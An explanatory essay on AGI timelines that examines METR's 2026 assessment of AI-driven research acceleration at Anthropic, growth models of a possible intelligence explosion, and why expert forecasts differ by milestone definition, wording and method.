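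Marcus's case is weaker if he means that developers must build symbolic reasoning into the system. In its main ARC-AGI-3 runs, GPT-6 Astra had no tool for running code, but it invented a compact notation for its notes, writing its plan in one game as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and compared the program's predictions with what happened. Astra seems to have learned when an explicit model would be useful and how to make one. Symbols may well be necessary for this kind of problem, but an LLM can apparently create them without a built-in symbolic system.

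More symbolic methods would help with only some of the remaining failures, such as errors in simple text procedures like sorting a list. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 of these errors on Humanity's First Exam. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote down a different answer, which a few lines of code would avoid. But the smallest models made 111 of the 132 errors, so preventing them would improve the leading models only a little.

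A program can't count mugs until something has identified them, so it doesn't help much with misperception. Program search has even more trouble with open-ended work, because it needs a test that separates good candidates from bad ones. A program could have checked that every number in Epoch AI's chart matched the data. But the graders complained that the chart had too much in it, and nobody knows how to write a program that reliably decides what to leave out.

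## Could AI do the missing research itself?

Even if AGI needs several more advances, it could arrive soon if AI does much of the research. A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, so it could assign some to memory and others to world models. The four parallel problems in the earlier example took about 10.4 years on average. If AI doubled the speed of all this work, the average would fall to 5.2 years. If the speed kept rising, the average would fall much further.

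### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

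Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, and 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
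| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 to 1.9.

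METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case comparing its scores with theirs is misleading.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause. One employee told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI can't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training,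 though researchers described early signs of it doing so.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. That may be true, but the redactions leave the public with METR's judgement and a benchmark trend that could mean several things.

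Anthropic's statements show how much the private details can matter. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with these figures, but most readers would have imagined a smaller number.

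### Is AI really the cause?

The best rival explanation is that Anthropic got a boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had gotten a year earlier. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration was in OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025. If so, each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

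This would fit METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, since the industry's best models were already improving quickly before Anthropic sped up. METR could reply that it gives other factors a large role in late 2025 and credits AI mainly with keeping the pace high a year later. But nostalgebraist also observes that OpenAI's faster pace lasted after 2024, so a boost from RL can apparently persist without much help from AI in doing the research. The public benchmarks can't settle this. METR may have good evidence against this explanation, but if so, it is in the redacted material.

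OpenAI's models show a separate, much sharper acceleration. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

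In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks ordinary human work could explain the jump. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the methods it had saved up, and quickly ran several larger training runs with computing power it already had. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a sevenfold speedup from AI, and if it is right, the loss will soon fall more slowly again.

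### How much help would it take to double progress?

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. Models could still improve only twice as fast, because most projects include steps that AI doesn't shorten. Suppose a project takes 55 days of programming and analysis, 30 days of waiting for training runs, and 15 days of deciding what to try. If AI makes the first part 12 times faster, the project takes about 50 days instead of 100. If AI did that part instantly, the project would still take 45 days.

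In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works in the other direction, starting from a doubling of progress and inferring how much help researchers must be getting. She had no part in METR's assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps.

A model's capabilities depend on its training computation and its developer's methods. If computation isn't growing any faster, better methods have to make up the whole difference. If they supplied half of the earlier progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, since AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

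Researchers also need chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*, are equally important:

research output = L^0.5 × C^0.5

With the same chips, labour must increase fourfold to double the output and ninefold to triple it.

Finally, good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster research uses them up sooner. Anthropic therefore needs more and more help from AI to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by about 10. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

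Cotra notes how close this is to the 12 that staff reported. But METR regards the Slack polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. If AI really multiplied labour by 4, methods would improve twice as fast under Cotra's formula. Assuming that methods previously supplied half of all progress, overall progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast. This is still a large effect and is within METR's range.

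### From METR's estimate to a forecast of 2027

The AI Futures Project used METR's assessment to revise its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives this figure, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. The other factors then contribute 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and the two multiply to 2.

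The result depends heavily on the inputs. If Anthropic's pace has risen by only 1.3 times, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at about 1.2. If the pace has tripled, the contribution is 2.4. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers gives a contribution of 1.3.

Lifland and colleagues use several methods to predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive. Research taste, in the first row below, is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

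| Method | Date of SAR | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues but doesn't increase |
| Extend the growth in staff-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff reports are accurate, and uplift grows exponentially |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 | The last tasks are no harder to automate than the trend suggests |
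| Extend the growth in the speedup that each index point brings | July or December 2027 | The size of this effect keeps rising steadily |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Sometime in 2027 | A software-only intelligence explosion happens |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) | The 1.7 figure is right, and automation speeds up further research |

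Most of these dates don't depend on an intelligence explosion. The first method gives 2027 even if progress never speeds up again, which makes it harder to dismiss. But Davidson's model assumes the explosion that sceptics doubt, so it can't help persuade them.

The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence, which comes from METR's assessment, Anthropic's automation data and reports from Anthropic's staff. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, or its staff overestimate how useful AI is, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

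The February 2027 date also requires AI to have better judgement than direct tests suggest. In the typical run that passes the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Yet in *TASTE*, Claude Fable 5 did much worse than experienced researchers at choosing between AI safety proposals, and Epoch AI's graders criticised newer models' research. Choosing between such proposals may be a different skill from choosing the next training experiment, but if AI's taste is worse than the model assumes, the date should be later. Lifland and colleagues get a later date when they also require the speedup to have been 1.2 in May.

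The filter raises another problem. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more in November. Keeping only those runs treats the 1.7 as a fact. Suppose instead that METR would reach a conclusion like this one 80% of the time if the true speedup were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. Starting from 4%, the chance that the speedup is really that large is

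(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

Someone who distrusted the old model would start higher than 4%, and Lifland and colleagues now have good reason to distrust it. They list possible explanations for its error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. Until they know why the model was wrong, its other predictions, such as how quickly progress would accelerate after SAR, are also less reliable.

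The group's August forecast shows how much depends on the current value of AI's help. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, predicted when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Their simplest model assumes that coding uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The wait is then

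5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. He had deliberately chosen a lower uplift than the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April. If the uplift were already 12, the wait would be about four months.

After the METR report, all the update's authors expected SAR to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. This seems too confident if based on the METR report alone, since METR's range includes speedups that wouldn't have been very surprising under the update's own model. But their argument can hold even if some of the estimates are wrong. If the recent pace merely continues, SAR could still arrive before the end of the decade.

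### Does each improvement bring the next one sooner?

AI that speeds up research doesn't necessarily cause an explosion. It depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of software quality doubles the speed at which it works. Each doubling also takes *m* times as much research as the one before, because the easier ideas are gone. The time each doubling takes, *T*, then changes by a constant factor:

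Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ × m / 2

Each doubling takes less time than the last if *m* is less than 2, and more time if *m* is more than 2, even though the AI keeps improving. Economists describe the same condition in terms of returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if doubling the total research ever done more than doubles software quality.

So far the model assumes that research needs only labour. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, twice as much labour makes research only √2 (about 1.41) times as fast under Cotra's formula. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes six.

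| Doubling | *m* = 1.5 | *m* = 2.5 | *m* = 1.5, with fixed computing power for experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Third | 3.4 | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| Fourth | 2.5 | 11.7 | 7.2 |
| Fifth | 1.9 | 14.6 | 7.6 |
| **Total** | **18.3** | **49.2** | **33.9** |

When *m* is 1.5 and labour is all that matters, the waits between doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only 24 months. This can't happen, so *m* must rise as software approaches the best that the chips can run. If computing power for experiments is fixed, the same value of *m* produces steady progress that slowly fades. An explosion would then require *m* to be below 1.41, or labour to matter more than Cotra assumes.

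A fixed supply of chips probably slows research less than the last column suggests. Better software can train a model of a given quality with less computation, so the same chips can run more experiments. But some discoveries may only show up in experiments as large as the biggest training runs, and those will need less computation only if developers stop making their models bigger. A company could also buy more chips, but then the growth would not come from software alone.

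*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, and the public data cover too short a period to estimate *m*. A pace that doubled once and then stayed level would fit every column of the table, because people still do much of the research and Anthropic has kept adding chips and staff.

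### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of a software-only explosion over the next three years at about 10–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that they agreed on much more than he expected, including that even a 10–20% chance justifies serious planning.

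Erdil describes the explosion as a feedback loop that continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fizzles out, and produces about ten years of progress in six months. He says the evidence doesn't justify high confidence that this will happen, but he doesn't say it is impossible.

Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal speed. In the growth model's accelerating case, each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, so progress reaches that speed after about ten doublings. Ten doublings amount to a thousandfold improvement in software on the same chips, which would have taken nearly seven years at the historical rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. Progress would reach that speed only if *m* stayed low throughout those doublings.

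Even if Anthropic's speedup is real, it is little evidence about returns that far ahead, so someone could accept METR's whole assessment and still give the explosion a low probability. For the same reason, though, anyone who gives it a low probability needs some view about where returns will run out, and there has been no obvious limit in past progress yet.

Kokotajlo argues that companies are close to fully automating AI research, and thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and says that today's limitations, such as how much data AI needs to learn something, will "melt away relatively quickly". If he is right, the number of abilities AI still lacks is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because AI would do the research needed to develop them.

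This reply works only if AI can do the research without the missing ability. An AI that can't learn from months of experience might still invent a better memory system, just as people without wings invented aeroplanes. But finding that system might take a six-month research project, which the AI couldn't manage if it forgot why its earlier attempts failed. People would then have to manage the project, or solve the memory problem themselves, before the explosion could begin.

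### Will AI find new ideas or only run experiments faster?

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) predicts a huge acceleration in engineering but not an explosion. He says researchers at the top companies overestimate how soon AI will replace them because they see how quickly it is improving at infrastructure. He agrees that models will become superhuman at programming large groups of chips within a few years. He expects them to make experiments much easier to run, but he doesn't think this will make the models very different in nature.

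His reason is that much of this engineering is easy to check. A program can measure how many tokens a chip processes per second or how much an answer costs, so AI agents can keep trying changes and retain the ones that work. Researchers have no such measure of whether an entirely new way of learning is worth a year of effort. Lambert therefore thinks good ideas will become more valuable relative to good programming.

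If he is right, AI will speed up the scaling of present methods more than the search for the missing ones. It could make LLMs much cheaper while leaving continual learning unsolved. A benchmark of a whole company's progress would still rise quickly, because it includes the gains from ordinary improvements.

Lambert does think, however, that AI could automate pretraining research within two or three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for the current class of models. He also expects AI to find many connections between distant scientific fields. The ideas needed for AGI may be of the kinds he thinks AI could find. RL on reasoning problems changed what models could do, and making it work took a lot of experimentation. If Anthropic's researchers used to skip ideas that took two days to test, some of those ideas may have been important.

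Making programming easier helps less if chips limit the number of experiments. Suppose a lab has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month, and 5% of its ideas work, so it finds five improvements. If AI writes code for 1,000 ideas of the same quality, the lab can test only 100 of them and still finds five. But if AI can pick out ideas with a 10% chance of working, the lab finds ten. Choosing which ideas to test therefore becomes more important as programming gets easier, unless AI also finds ways to test ideas with much less computation.

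OpenAI's data may show this happening. The LessWrong commenter Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that researchers' use of coding tools and tokens has risen by about 900% since July and code written per contributor has also risen steeply, but experiments per researcher have nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should be giving its researchers similar help. But the number of experiments doesn't show how large or well chosen they were, so OpenAI could be learning more from each one.

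OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide which systems to scale up. OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thinks AI's poor judgement could delay explosive growth for a long time. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked him and two other researchers in September for the most likely technical reason the world might not have superintelligence by 2036. Schulman said each new model catches up with people in some areas, but its weaknesses then hold up the work, especially its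 poor judgement and inability to check itself. He said people are amazed by a new model and call it AGI, but after a month it starts to feel dumb. He thinks this cycle could repeat more times than we expect.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said AI might become extremely good at everything in a benchmark or training environment, yet still fall short in the real world. This would happen if learning how to learn is very hard to generalise and nobody solves continual learning. He thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some improvement on tasks outside training.

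Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said that whether AI could do the missing research depends on how far the current recipe, a transformer trained with RL, is from the best learner that could run on a chip. A million copies of an AI can't improve a method past its limit, although people imagine that they will overcome every other bottleneck once AI is even 0.1% better than all humans at AI research. If a much better kind of learner exists, the copies would have to find it, which requires the type of new idea that Lambert doubts AI will supply.

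Schulman's argument allows for fast progress, since a company can fix each weakness as it appears, and AI can help. It also explains why a lab might keep accelerating for years without an intelligence explosion. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at the old speed, research is at most ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit rises to a hundred times. The speed of research therefore depends far more on the last few tasks that need people than on the share that AI has automated.

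Some of the missing research also takes time that neither AI nor extra chips can remove. If testing whether a system keeps learning well in a job takes six months, and each design depends on the results of the last, even a very fast AI researcher could complete only two tests a year.

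## Why do forecasts of AGI differ by years or decades?

Forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some of that range reflects disagreement about how AI will progress, but much of it comes from forecasters predicting different events, or the same event under different conditions.

### What do forecasters currently predict?

Most recent revisions have moved forecasts earlier. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all thought it likely to arrive in 2027. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

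Demis Hassabis said earlier in the year that AGI was three to five years away. By October he expected it in two to three, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026). On November 25, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

Larger groups tend to give later dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a combined forecast from the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold, which gave an even chance of AGI by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the latest answers from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

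| Forecaster | Date stated | Milestone | Forecast | Main bottleneck named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Automating AI research |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI: better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Automating AI research |
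| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI: can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 | None given |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | None given |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Inconsistency, and inability to invent hypotheses |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | How far software can improve with fixed chips and data |
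| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | None given |
| Metaculus and Manifold | December 2025 | AGI, as each platform defines it | 50% by 2030 | None given |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens | None given |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as for LEAP experts | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2047 if it happens | None given |

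The last three rows are older than the rest. The platforms' forecast is a year old, and the LEAP panel answered before GPT-6 Astra, METR's assessment and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Both groups would probably give earlier dates now, though we can't tell how much earlier.

LEAP's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts consider 80% likely. If it does, they give a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% on this conditional forecast, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the two figures, so the overall median is around 2057. This is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions. News reports that put 2050 next to Hassabis's 2028 would therefore understate the gap in one respect, but they would also be comparing different milestones.

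### How much of the gap comes from different milestones?

LEAP's milestone requires an AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The AI must be commercially available, and running it must cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that such an AI exists.

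TED-AI requires more skill than LEAP's milestone, because the AI has to beat the best experts rather than strong professionals, but it doesn't have to be cheap or on sale. Suppose a company has an AI in 2028 that is better than every expert, but it costs 20 times as much as a person and only the company's own staff can use it. The AI Futures Project would say TED-AI had arrived in 2028, while LEAP's panelists could correctly answer that their milestone hadn't. The price might take another two years to fall, and the panel might take another year to agree.

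Forecasters can also disagree even when their dates are similar. Legg and Hassabis both expect their milestones within about three years, but Hassabis's is much harder, since most people couldn't derive general relativity. If Legg is right that minimal AGI will probably arrive before 2028, and Hassabis is right about 2028 or 2029, AI would go from typical human ability to the whole human range in a year or two. Someone could accept Legg's forecast and still think Hassabis's is far too early.

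Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes six things people mean by "AI timelines". They include the time until an AI with certain abilities exists, until AI has taken over AI research, until it has some effect on the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. An AI lab's employee, an economist and someone worried about losing control of AI could each reasonably use a different meaning when they give a date.

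Forecasters also report different points on the same probability curve. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues named *AI 2027* (2025) after the year they thought most likely, but their median dates were somewhat later. Many readers took 2027 as the central forecast, so Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 to correct this.

### How can Erdil give both 20% before 2029 and a median of 2040?

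According to Patel, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, but his median for full automation is 2040.

The two are consistent if his forecast combines two kinds of future. In one, the explosion happens and full automation follows within a few years. In the other, AI keeps improving without an explosion. If the first has a 20% chance, the second has to contribute another 30 percentage points by 2040 for the total to reach 50%:

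0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5

So if there is no explosion before 2029, Erdil would give full automation a 37.5% chance of arriving by 2040. If the chance were the same each year from 2029 on, it would be about 4% a year, and the median arrival date in these futures would be around 2046. These numbers are only an illustration, since Erdil didn't divide up his forecast this way.

Someone who agreed with Erdil about everything except the explosion, and gave it a 51% chance instead of 20%, would have a median before 2029 if full automation followed immediately. A difference of 31 percentage points about one event would move the median by more than 11 years. Kokotajlo is roughly in this position, since he puts the explosion above 50%. Patel reports that the two agreed their probabilities weren't hugely different, although "next year" and "2040" sound like incompatible worldviews.

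Full automation may also be a different milestone. If it includes physical work, companies have to build enough robots as well as good enough software. An AI smarter than every expert could help design robot factories, but people and machines would still have to build them.

### How much does the wording of a question matter?

The best demonstration that wording affects forecasts is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. They randomly gave respondents different versions of the questions, so the differences between the answers show the effect of wording. The survey is too old to tell us much about what researchers think now, but the AI Futures Project cites its results as a warning about relying on expert surveys.

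Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a difference of 69 years.

The difference is hard to justify, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. Respondents may have thought that a job involves things a list of tasks leaves out, such as responsibility and trust. The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before estimating when all occupations could be automated, people given that version considered several particular jobs and tried to think of one that would be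 among the last to go. Imagining the hardest case may have made complete automation seem further away.

Grace and colleagues found a smaller effect from asking for a probability instead of a date. Respondents who gave the chance of a milestone within a fixed number of years implied later dates than those who gave the year in which the chance would reach a fixed level. A person with a well-formed forecast would give equivalent answers to both versions, so many respondents probably made up their forecasts on the spot.

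A year earlier, the survey's date for tasks had been 2060. AI researchers moved their forecast by 13 years in the year ChatGPT became famous, but asking about occupations instead of tasks changed it by five times as much.

LEAP had a different problem with wording. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The original report treated those percentages as the probabilities of the three outcomes. But a panelist who is certain that progress will be on the border between slow and moderate should predict an even split between those two descriptions. Reporting this as a 50% chance of slow progress makes a confident forecast look uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after critics explained the error, as it notes in *Introducing LEAP*.

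The panel's AGI question avoids this by asking how likely more than half the panel is to agree that AGI exists. But the answers are still forecasts of agreement, which may come later than AGI itself, as September's dispute over whether AGI had arrived suggests.

### How does the forecasting method change the date?

Forecasters who choose the same milestone can still get very different dates from the same data. The simplest method is to extend a trend, as the AI Futures Project originally did when it used METR's time horizons to predict when coding would be fully automated. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough for full automation, or whether any would be, and people strongly disagree about how much the trend will speed up.

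The table shows how much these choices matter by giving the dates when the time horizon would reach three possible requirements. It starts from the 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR measured in May 2026 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

| Time horizon required | Doubles every 6.4 months | Doubles every 4 months | First doubling takes 4 months, and each one takes 10% less time than the last |
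| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One working month | June 2029 | April 2028 | November 2027 |
| One working year | May 2031 | June 2029 | June 2028 |
| Three working years | March 2032 | January 2030 | August 2028 |

The slowest rate is METR's trend since 2019, and the 4-month rate is close to recent estimates. All nine dates start from the same measurement but span more than four years. In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three working years to one, which would make the date in the middle column seven months earlier.

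The last column uses a very simple growth model in which progress speeds up as AI improves. The AI Futures Project's full model calculates how much faster AI makes the research that produces better AI. The difficulty of the milestone matters less when progress accelerates. Raising the requirement from a month to three years delays the date by 33 months in the first column but only nine in the last. This helps explain why people who expect an explosion often seem unconcerned about how many abilities AI still lacks. Their dates are also very sensitive to the assumed rate of acceleration. Mowshowitz warns that small changes in that rate can dramatically change when things happen.

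Historical base rates usually give much later dates. Researchers have worked on AI since 1956, so they have spent 70 years without producing AGI. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that something will happen in the next *n* years if it hasn't happened in *T* years of trying:

P = n / (T + n + 1)

This gives AGI about a 16% chance by 2040 and an even chance by 2097.

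But the formula gives a year of work by a few dozen people in the 1950s the same weight as a year of work by today's industry. If researchers do as much AI research in the next five years as they did in the previous 70, and we count research instead of years, the formula gives about a 50% chance of AGI by 2031. Because the answer depends so heavily on what we count, base rates are most useful when there is little other evidence, and they seem a poor reason to ignore six years of direct evidence about LLMs.

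Another approach divides the path to AGI into steps and multiplies their probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* reached its conclusion this way. One commenter objected that the steps were correlated. For example, if companies produce far more chips and power, AGI will probably also be cheaper to run. As in the earlier example of four advances, treating such steps as independent makes the final probability too low.

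Expert judgement can combine all these methods and draw on evidence that no model contains, but it is difficult to check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An expert whose median is 2050 may consider 2035 and 2070 quite plausible, so two experts with medians 15 years apart may still find each other's dates plausible.

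The panel's judgements can also go out of date quickly. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A year later, AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says that superforecasters underestimated recent progress even more than AI experts did.

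### Do forecasters disagree about the main bottleneck?

Forecasters who expect AGI later don't always expect slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster benchmark progress. But it also notes that someone can expect human-level AI later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is, and describes this as a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project.

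Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots to do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Few people would call that slow progress, but his median date for full automation is 13 years later. He must think that a lot of work remains after AI can do those things.

LEAP's experts also see a long gap between benchmarks and AGI. Their median forecast for when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Both groups put AGI about 20 years later. Such a long gap would be surprising if long software tasks contain most of what a job requires, but expected if the hard part is learning a particular job, dealing with unclear goals or judging open-ended work.

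Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to remove today's limitations quickly, so he thinks a missing ability matters mostly if it prevents AI from doing that research. Erdil doubts that automated research can go that far with fixed chips and data. They could agree on exactly what today's systems can do and still give very different dates for AGI.

Hassabis is harder to classify. He has said that AI needs to be more consistent and able to invent hypotheses, and 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. His short forecast implies that he expects researchers to solve these problems within about three years. Most of the other forecasts in the table don't specify a bottleneck, so it is hard to know what evidence should change them. If a lab solved continual learning next month, for example,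 Kokotajlo might hardly change his date, while someone who considers it the last major obstacle should expect AGI much sooner.

### Will slow adoption delay the effects?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, more than progress in AI's capabilities will. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, but they disagree with people who think a sufficiently intelligent AI would remove every obstacle to its own use.

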